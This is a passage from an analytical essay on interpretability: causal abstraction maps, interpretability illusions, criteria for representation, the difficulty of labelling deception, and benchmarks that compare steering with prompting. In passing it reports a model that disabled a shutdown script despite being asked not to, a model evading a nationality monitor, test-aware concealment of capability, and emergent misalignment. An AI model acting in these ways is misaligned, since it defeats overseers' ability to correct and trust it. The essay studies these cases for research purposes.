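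An interchange intervention with (1, 1, 3, 5) as the base and (0, 2, 3, 3) as the source for B₁ sets the new variables to 42.1, 17.2 and 17.3. No input produces that combination, so we can choose which activations it corresponds to. In these codes B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so the circuit outputs "yes". By the third assumption, some activations in this layer make the rest of the network output "yes" too. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many nearby activations do the same. That is enough to give every mixed combination its own activations, so the map stays one-to-one and the network passes every test.

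This result requires only that the network produce different activations for different inputs and have some activations that lead to each answer. The map supplies everything else, including a table of the algorithm's answer to each input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and suggest that one might read the proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm, at least in principle. That reading is generous, because a developer who followed the recipe would use the algorithm to work out an answer and then put the network into a state already known to produce that answer. The algorithm need not correspond to anything the network does on its own. Someone with a list of such states could get the same answers by picking from the list.

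### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map and measured their IIA on interventions not used in training. The first kind leaves the activations unchanged and searches for the best individual units. The second is linear and rotates the activations, as DAS does. The third and most flexible is a reversible neural network, which can also bend and stretch the activation space.

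They began with the hierarchical equality task, using a network with three layers of 16 units that was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, IIA for the circuit with both equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With the reversible network, it was close to perfect in every layer. The equality variables were therefore hard to locate in later layers in the original study partly because it used rotations to look for them.

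The next experiments used networks with random weights. DAS had failed on small random networks in the original experiments, but the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks the same size as the trained one. Guessing gives about 50%.

A harder test used Pythia, a family of language models released with snapshots from many stages of training. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name if the order is ABAB and with the first if it is ABBA.

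Of the four models, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm perfectly with models of all four sizes when the weights were random. After training, they could still align it with the models of 31 million and 70 million weights, which hadn't learned the task, though less accurately. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer alignment map reached a nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

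These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. The proof suggests an explanation. Swapping a variable between two different inputs creates a combination of activations that the network does not produce on its own. A flexible map can send that combination to activations that produce the right name, even if the network gets the name wrong on both inputs.

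Linear maps gave more sensible results. On the largest model, their IIA started low and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, becoming nearly perfect only at the end of training. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear maps may also have learned some of the task themselves.

### Memorised alignments

One can object that a map which aligns an untrained network has only memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues largely concede this, describing the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They say the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that it would work on inputs outside that data.

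Their tests used new sentences, but the names in them had also occurred in training. When they tested on names that were not in the training data, even complex maps could not align the untrained 410-million-weight model. The main text presents this as a failure of the learned map in general, but according to the appendix it happened only with the untrained model. With the trained model, the non-linear map still gave a perfect alignment on new names, and the linear map gave a fairly high one.

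This is the best answer to the theorem among these results. Changing the names was enough to distinguish a network that can do the task from one that can't, without restricting the maps to linear ones. The evidence comes from one task and one model size, and it doesn't address how to choose between two algorithms when the network does solve the task.

No kind of map could fit one of the hypotheses about hierarchical equality, the algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, much as it had in the original DAS experiments. Despite the low IIA, the information was still in the network, but it was hard to extract. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their network and found no two with the same activations, and nine repetitions gave the same result. In the last layer, though, the closest pair of inputs with the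 same answer was about 270 times closer together than the closest pair with different answers.

The reversible network reached an IIA of over 99% on its training examples when it was given only 1,000 of them. With 1,280,000, it could not get above 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. A larger map might have succeeded. A low IIA can therefore mean either that the network does not use a variable or that the map was too weak to build one.

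### Restricting the map to straight lines

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Most research on causal abstraction in language models already does so, because it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces (lines, planes and flat spaces with more dimensions). This hypothesis is less strict than the older idea that each piece of information has its own units.

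Sutter and colleagues tested the remedy on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair also matches. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either is true. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either of the other pairs does, then answers "yes" if both are true. The two algorithms give the same answer on every input.

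They trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second. With linear maps, they could tell which algorithm a network used. In the layer where the researchers had placed the variables, the right algorithm had a perfect IIA in both groups, while the wrong one reached only about 0.75 in networks trained on the first algorithm and about 0.65 in those trained on the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is a serious failure because a developer using non-linear maps would have had excellent evidence for a false account of the network.

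But it was not a fair test of linear maps, because the training method forced the networks to hold each variable in a designated group of units, where a linear map can always find it. Networks trained without that constraint may not arrange their variables this way. In an ordinary network trained on the same task, the first algorithm's score under linear maps in the later layers rose and then fell during training, while its score under non-linear maps stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have used a simple encoding at first and then moved to a non-linear one, though they say this needs more investigation.

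They also list research that counts against the hypothesis in its simplest form. Language models appear to place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, and some recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, store sequences non-linearly. The circle is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems to be, because it lies in a plane, and a linear map that picks out that plane can move the whole representation of a day from one input to another. The circle does refute the stronger idea that every concept is a single direction that can be turned up or down.

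The dilemma in the paper's title follows from these results. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow all maps, they can find any algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose something in between. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier, after finding that a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of detecting it in the network. Several ways to penalise complex probes were proposed, but researchers never agreed on one.

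### Many accounts of one small network

Fixing the encoding would help less if many accounts still fit the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this by checking every possibility in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three units each. Every variable had to correspond to particular units and ranges of activation, and they used no rotations or reversible networks.

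They first searched for circuits by running every subset of the network's parts and connections with everything else removed, and keeping those that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every unit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, which gives 45,543 labelled circuits for a network with six hidden units.

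They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. So the test that DAS relies on did not identify a unique algorithm, or a unique location for either one.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of fits in the other direction rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such fit, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The numbers fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because this left them with fewer spare parts.

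XOR has only four combinations of inputs, even with the little noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A task with more varied inputs might rule out most of the alternatives, but they also found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They don't claim that language models have the same problem, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why.

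It is less clear that a developer should care. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms posit different quantities but give the same predictions, so engineers can use either. If several accounts of a network all correctly predict the results of the interventions a developer wants to make, the developer can use any of them. But the comparison holds only as far as the accounts agree. Physicists can prove that the two forms of mechanics are equivalent, while the 85 circuits are known to agree only on the inputs the researchers tried.

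### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already raised a related problem for linear maps. They argued that an interchange intervention along a direction can change a network's output as predicted even though the network does not use that direction to carry the information. They called this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how it can happen. Its input is a number x, and its units are

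h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

with the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore outputs x, and the information travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it's always zero.

We can also swap the position along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂ in the base, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction carried x, and the same holds for every pair of inputs. But the swap leaves h₃ unchanged. It takes the value of x from h₁ and changes the output through h₂, a path that the network never uses on its own.

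Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who helped develop DAS, replied that their critics' way of evaluating the method may have produced such illusions, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. They also argued that a direction found by DAS still lets people predict and manipulate the network's behaviour, whatever path the effect takes. Méloux and colleagues think this resolves the dispute once everyone states what they want from an explanation.

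That is only partly true for control. Someone who wants to change the output of the three-unit network can use the misleading direction. But if a developer wants to stop the network from passing on x, and cuts the outgoing connections of h₁ and h₂ because the experiment seemed to locate x there, the output won't change for any input. The experiment found units that can be used to change the output, and the developer mistook them for the units the network uses to pass on x. Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't prevent this mistake, because the misleading direction is linear.

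### Whether an encoding is more structure

Someone who thinks causal structure is enough could accept all this and reply that an encoding is just more structure. Saying that B₁ lies along certain directions in the first layer specifies which activations to change, and by how much, to change the output. That description includes nothing about what B₁ represents or whether anything in the network is felt. On this view, the theorem shows that a diagram without its encoding is incomplete, and the complete map of a network includes both.

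This seems right about any particular encoding once somebody has found it, but it is less convincing about the rule for choosing one. A one-to-one translation preserves the results of every intervention, so those results can't show that a straight encoding is better than a bent one. The reason for preferring the straight one has to come from elsewhere, just as Newman's critics needed a reason to prefer one relation to the other 65,535.

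The network's architecture gives one reason to expect linear encodings. Each layer of a language model multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results, so a later layer can read off a linear direction in a single step, whereas a variable spread over a complicated surface takes more computation to recover. A developer can know this without knowing what any state means. But it creates only a presumption, because networks also apply non-linear functions between those steps. Sutter and colleagues note that there is therefore no reason, before looking, to expect all information to be encoded linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard think linear maps may be a sensible starting point, but they expect that researchers will also have to deal with the more complex shapes that networks form in training, and cite two 2026 studies of those shapes.

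Description length may be a better guide. If structure is compressibility, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, then the description has to include the map. The map in the proof has an entry for every possible input, so together with the algorithm it is no shorter than a list of the network's answers, and by that standard the two describe no structure in the network. The Pythia results fit this idea, since the largest model needed a map of several layers before it had learned the task, but only one or two layers by the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear hypothesis here because the results with linear maps closely match the model's performance, but that they cannot justify this formally. Counting bits would be one way to do so, although the count depends on the language used to write the map.

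Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on prediction. They imagine a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and who then sees arrows that point up or down. If the child really has the circuit, the child should need no new machinery to handle the arrows, only to treat "up" and "down" as further values that can match or differ. Similarly, a good translation of a network should keep working on new kinds of input, and one that fails at best described a narrower ability. Smithson gives a similar answer to Newman: he would keep only the relations that explain a theory's success.

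To apply this test, however, someone has to decide which new inputs belong to the task. Sutter and colleagues changed the names but kept the sentence pattern because they took the task to be about who receives the mango, regardless of the people's names. They could not have learned that from an unlabelled causal diagram.

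## The view that control requires knowing what states represent

Sutter and colleagues could choose new test sentences only because they knew what the task was about. Some people think developers always rely on this kind of knowledge when they try to control a model through its internals, and so need to know what its internal states represent. People who hold this view can offer three arguments.

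One argument for this view is that an instruction such as "stop the model from deceiving users" is about content, so someone has to find the states with that content before a developer can carry it out by editing the network. Williams and colleagues point out that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals assumes that deception depends on internal states as well as behaviour. A looser definition would count a model as deceptive whenever its answers predictably mislead people.

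Another argument is that knowing what a state represents helps to predict what it will do in untested situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. Its past behaviour may fit two explanations. If the dog is trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, it should give up when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it has only learned that whining opens the door, it will probably keep whining.

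The last argument is that most edits to a network change more than one thing, and a causal map can list the changes without showing which are bad. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. One hides the model's ability to write malware when the model detects a regulator's tests, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one holds back a diagnosis from users with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A developer should remove the first circuit and keep the other two.

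This last argument gives weaker support than it seems to for the view that control requires knowing what internal states represent. A detailed causal map would distinguish the three circuits, because they respond to different inputs and affect different outputs. The developer still has to understand those inputs and outputs, and to make an ethical judgement that can't be derived from any account of the network. The argument about prediction concerns internal states most clearly.

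### Harding's three criteria

If content matters, developers need a way to find out what a state represents. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* shows how to test the three conditions for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from her. In her main hypothetical example, BERT has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb.

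The first criterion is information, which a researcher can check by training a probe for parts of speech on some sentences and testing it on others. The second is use. To test for it, the researcher edits the activations to make the part of speech less certain and sees whether BERT's judgements get worse. If *h* is the list of activations, *a*(*h*) the edited list and *g* a probe for part of speech, the edit must satisfy

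H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For example, if a word can only be a noun or a verb, a probe that gives "verb" a probability of 90% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that gives it 50% has an entropy of 1 bit.

The inequality must hold for every accurate probe that could plausibly model how the rest of the network reads the information. Harding suggests using only linear probes and the smallest ones that work, but says that which probes should count is an open problem. So the problem of choosing an encoding also arises for her test.

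The third criterion is that misrepresentation must be possible. To test whether BERT misrepresents "waltzes", the researcher edits the activations so that the probes' outputs move towards "noun", the correct answer. If BERT did misrepresent the word, the edit should raise the probability it gives to the sentence being grammatical.

To support a hypothesis about what a state represents, an edit has to change the output in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that is evidence that the model used that information. If the model instead switches to "was" with 99% and "were" with 1%, the edit has disturbed something else.

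Harding therefore also requires the edit to leave the outputs of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so researchers must choose properties that could explain the behaviour, and some of those may not match any human concept. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. The "afraid" direction in Claude could be such a case, if no edit can change the fear without also changing the description of the situation.

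*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. That makes those claims less useful for control, because a state that represents part of speech when BERT judges grammar might do something different in another task, and the developer would have to test it again. The paper also argues that misrepresentation needn't be one of the criteria. But developers have a practical reason to keep Harding's test for misrepresentation, since it is the one they can use to look for the cause of an error.

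### Looking for beliefs

A liar says something they believe is false, so one way to look for lies is to compare what a model says with what it believes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes often relied on features that merely correlated with truth in the training statements. For example, the probes failed to generalise to negated statements.

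Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that a state which carries information about truth is not a belief unless the system acts on it. Williams and colleagues say that a further study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark was partly a response to such concerns. Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to test whether their probes generalised, then changed activations along the directions the probes had found. This made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

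In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for a belief-like state. Accuracy means the state tends to track what is true, and use means the model's behaviour depends on it. These two correspond to Harding's information and use. Coherence means the states fit together logically, so that a model that treats a claim as true treats its negation as false. Uniformity means a single method of reading truth from the activations works across subjects. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

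The failure on negations is a reason for caution about the argument from prediction. Someone who accepted the label "truth" would have wrongly expected the probes to work on negated sentences. A label lets researchers make predictions about new cases, but they have to test those cases to find out whether the label is right. They can use coherence and uniformity to choose which cases to test.

Even a good truth detector would reveal only part of what a developer wants to know. David Chalmers argued in 2025 for propositional interpretability, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is a complete claim, such as "the house is on fire", and attitudes to it include believing it, wanting it to be true and assigning it a probability. Believing that the house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire, but a feature labelled "fire" might be active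 in both cases.

Chalmers calls the central challenge thought logging, or building a system that records a model's relevant attitudes over time. Such a log would provide much of what a developer needs, according to the argument from goals, since an intention to create a false belief would appear in it. SAE features fall far short of this because their labels usually name single concepts. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question whether and how models combine representations of objects and properties into representations of whole facts.

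### The problem of labelling deception

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet establish whether a deception detector works. A test needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, people have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

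Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model described the other applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might just have learned to write more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second is more likely, but say someone would have to investigate.

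Role play creates a different difficulty. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has been told about a security breach and must answer the President's questions about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation to be real. When they asked it who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed a researcher in AI safety or machine learning.

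A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. Models given MASK prompts also nearly always returned to their real identity when told that they could stop role-playing. Someone who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be training a lie detector on a sincere mistake.

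Researchers who study animals face similar problems, but they usually know what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and can infer what it believes from what it does. Researchers who study language models are unsure of both what a model wants and what it believes. They can change the situation in the prompt to see how the model responds, as with the sceptical dog owner, but the new prompt may change the model's beliefs or start another role play.

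Smith and colleagues considered several ways around this and found none sufficient. One is to label examples of deception using the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states its intention to deceive. A detector tested only on such examples might be recognising talk of deception, and could miss a model that deceives without writing about it. Another is to train a false belief into a model so that researchers know what it believes. This doesn't always work, especially if the belief is implausible, so researchers still have to check what the model believes.

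These problems support the claim that deception is a matter of content, but they also weaken two of the arguments for the view. Smith and colleagues follow Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. If so, we have to know a good deal about how a model would behave in untested situations before we can attribute a belief to it, so the belief is not extra evidence about those situations.

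The argument from goals also depends on there being an internal state to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where one piece moves and opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may make many discovered attacks without having any internal feature for them, because it finds each one separately by searching. If a model's deceptions arose similarly, a developer could know exactly what they wanted to prevent and still find no state to remove.

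### Removing features by their meaning

In two experiments, people improved a model's behaviour by judging what its features meant. Marks and colleagues described the first in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and called the method SHIFT. They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

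The classifier largely relied on gender. On balanced data, with men and women in both professions, it named the right profession only about 62% of the time. Marks and colleagues then found the SAE features that most affected the classifier, and a person looked at the text that activated each one. They set to zero the features that seemed to be about gender instead of profession. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to about 93% when they retrained the classifier without those features. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start also reached about 93%.

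Two comparisons help show what the human judgement contributed. Removing randomly chosen features made almost no difference, so the choice of features mattered. But Marks and colleagues also tried removing the features with the largest measured effect on how well the classifier detected gender, which didn't require anyone to interpret them. This worked about as well as SHIFT before retraining, but measuring the effect required balanced data, and SHIFT is meant for cases where such data isn't available.

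This is the best evidence for the content view among these studies. In the original training data, gender and profession always went together, so the data could not show which one the classifier ought to use. The person could tell because they understood both the task and the biographies. A structuralist can still point out that the person worked out what each feature meant from the inputs that activated it, which are part of its causal role, and from ordinary knowledge of what those inputs mean.

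Helena Casademunt and colleagues used human judgement at an earlier stage in 2025, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a model on a narrow task and find that it changes in unrelated ways. In one striking case, called emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to general questions. Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts, and removed them throughout fine-tuning:

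*h*_new = *h* − *V* *V*ᵀ *h*.

The columns of *V* are the unwanted directions, scaled and angled as in DAS. The formula subtracts the part of the activations that lies along these directions, so the network has to learn to do the task without them.

The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was being trained on. That reduction is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't by itself show that interpreting the directions mattered. Showing that would require comparing the method with removing an equal number of uninterpreted directions, chosen at random or by how much the activations vary along them.

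### Whether content is more structure

Functionalists, who think that causal role determines content, can accept much of this but reply that a good enough causal map already includes what each state represents. On this view, the person who sorted the features in SHIFT was reading part of that map.

The reply depends on whether the causal map covers only the network or also its surroundings and history. Iwan Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match between a network's internal structure and something in the world isn't enough to determine what the network represents, because such matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog doesn't represent the asteroids, because the match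 does nothing to explain its success at catching flies. What counts as success for the frog depends on its surroundings and history as well as its brain.

Williams applies this to a language model that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard the news. The network hasn't changed, but its answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, and still right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write next.

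Williams suggests that a model's training history determines which task it has. The first stage of training rewards likely continuations of text, whether or not they are true. Later training often uses people's ratings of how helpful and honest the answers are, so it rewards answers partly for being true. If he is right, two networks with the same internal structure could differ in whether "Warsaw" is a mistake, because their developers trained them differently.

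A structuralist can respond by extending the causal map to include the world outside the network. Harding mentions accounts of content based on "long-armed" roles, which extend beyond the model. This may save the claim that content is structural, but the structuralist must then give up the claim that the network's own causal structure is enough to determine content. A developer who had only the internal map could predict the answer "Warsaw" and might know how to change it to "Kraków", but could not tell from the map that it needed changing.

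Williams also suggests an experiment to test which outside structure a model relies on. Sydney may appear alongside Australia in text more often than Canberra does, so the pattern of word use differs from the real pattern of capitals. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to match one pattern or the other more closely and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of a similar experiment in 2023. They moved a model's activations for a city away from the values that a probe associated with the city's true latitude and longitude, and the model became much worse at identifying which country the city was in. But they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activations matched patterns of word use, so their result doesn't settle whether the model relied on geography or on how people write about it.

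## The view that control needs little knowledge of internals

Someone could try to make a language model name Kraków as Poland's capital without knowing whether the model relies on geography or on patterns of word use. They could add a report that the capital had moved there to the prompt, or fine-tune the model on articles that mention the move, and see whether the answer changed. Neither method requires a causal map of the network or a theory of what its states represent.

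People who hold this view think most control works like that. Fine-tuning does use the network's internals, since a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the output, but nobody has to know what any weight is for. Steering with a difference-of-means vector takes slightly more knowledge. A researcher runs the model on examples that contain a concept and on examples that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts:

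*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻).

The researcher has to choose suitable examples, but doesn't need to know what causes activity along *v* or how later layers use it.

People who hold this view can still see some value in structural knowledge, but they think it must be useful enough to justify the work of getting it. ARC could only partly explain a network with 432 weights, so anyone who proposes to map a language model should be able to name something developers could do with the map that they couldn't do with a prompt.

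### A change of direction at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks because it was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part does. The team can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and it doesn't ask everyone to abandon the attempt.

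The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was a major reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. But nobody knew how a lower but still sizeable error affected what an SAE could be used for. The researchers learned more by trying to use SAEs. They had expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data than other probes, but it mostly didn't. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that seem to track whether the model knows facts about a person or place. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for it worked better.

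The team now checks its work with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for longer-term goals, such as finding out whether a future model has a hidden aim. Concept ablation fine-tuning came from one such project, which the team supervised. The task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Casademunt and her colleagues tried several ideas that failed before finding one that worked.

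The team's other rule is to try the simplest methods first, usually prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing or steering, and to turn to more complicated ones only when these fail. Google DeepMind illustrates the rule with a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it received a message that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which of two instructions to put first, rather than self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

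This example shows that simple methods can answer a question that seems to require examining the model's internals. Changing the prompt was also a causal experiment, although the researchers intervened on the input instead of an internal variable. The experiment identified one wording that prevents the behaviour, but it did not show how the model would respond to wordings between a polite request and an absolute rule, which real users are likely to write.

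### Prompts and directions compared

A few examples can't show which method usually works best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is a large comparison by a group that included several of the researchers behind DAS. It tested how well different methods could make a model bring a given concept into its answers, and how well they could detect the concept in text.

They used two chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with roughly two and nine billion weights, and intervened at two layers of each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE features. The dictionary therefore always had a direction labeled with the concept, though the label could be inaccurate. For the methods that needed training data, another language model wrote examples, and each concept had 144 of them, half with the concept and half without.

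To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (*c*), how well it followed the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets nothing. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

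The table gives the average scores. Detection scores show how often a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (the best-known version of ReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
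| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, with ties counted as half a win. Its lead was also larger on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT and less than 0.2 for SAE features.

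The probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method, but adding its direction to the activations hardly steered the model. SAE features chosen with the training examples were also much better at detection than those chosen by label, but no better at steering. Someone can therefore know where in the activations to detect a concept without knowing how to use that location to change the output. ReFT-r1 did fairly well at both because Wu and colleagues trained its direction for both purposes.

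These results count against the idea that a labelled direction gives a developer better control than a sentence in English. They are weaker evidence against the value of causal structure, because the comparison did not include a causal map. An SAE does not describe how its directions affect one another. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the SAEs' poor results on their automatically generated labels, which tended to describe individual words and miss broader themes. Even prompting averaged less than 1 out of a possible 2, so none of the methods controlled these models well.

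The comparison may also favour prompting, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and every task in *AxBench* could be requested in words.

### Broad and fine-grained control

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, asked whether the answer depends on how specific the request is. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broadest request might be to sound enthusiastic. The middle level specifies how to do so, such as through celebratory emphasis, and the finest specifies a particular word, such as "hooray". Each level of each subject has eight concepts, with 70 questions for training, five for choosing the steering strength and 30 for the final test. Each question has one answer that shows the concept and a similar one that doesn't.

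A language model scored the answers much as in *AxBench*, but on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three subjects.

| Method | Broad | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

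The simple vector did as well as prompting at the broadest level but had almost no effect at the finest, perhaps because a single word has little influence on activations averaged over many answers. Training the vector to produce the preferred answers helped, but it still did much worse than a prompt, which can simply include the word. Performance dropped sharply in the same way in two other models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, though in those models the vectors were also somewhat behind prompting with examples at the broadest level.

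Xu and colleagues think this helps explain the results of *AxBench*, whose concepts came from SAE features and were often narrow. They also found, as Wu and colleagues had, that strengthening a vector brings out the concept more clearly but eventually makes the model worse at following instructions. A developer has to find the right strength by trial and error.

Prompting therefore still leads overall, though simple vectors can match it for broad changes of tone or attitude. SAE features have narrowed the gap since 2025. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used posts that people had tagged by topic to choose and label the features, which brought their score on *AxBench* close to LoRA's but still below prompting's. None of these comparisons used a model with more than about nine billion weights. SteerEval covers only single exchanges and one concept at a time, and leaves out safety-critical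 behaviour.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

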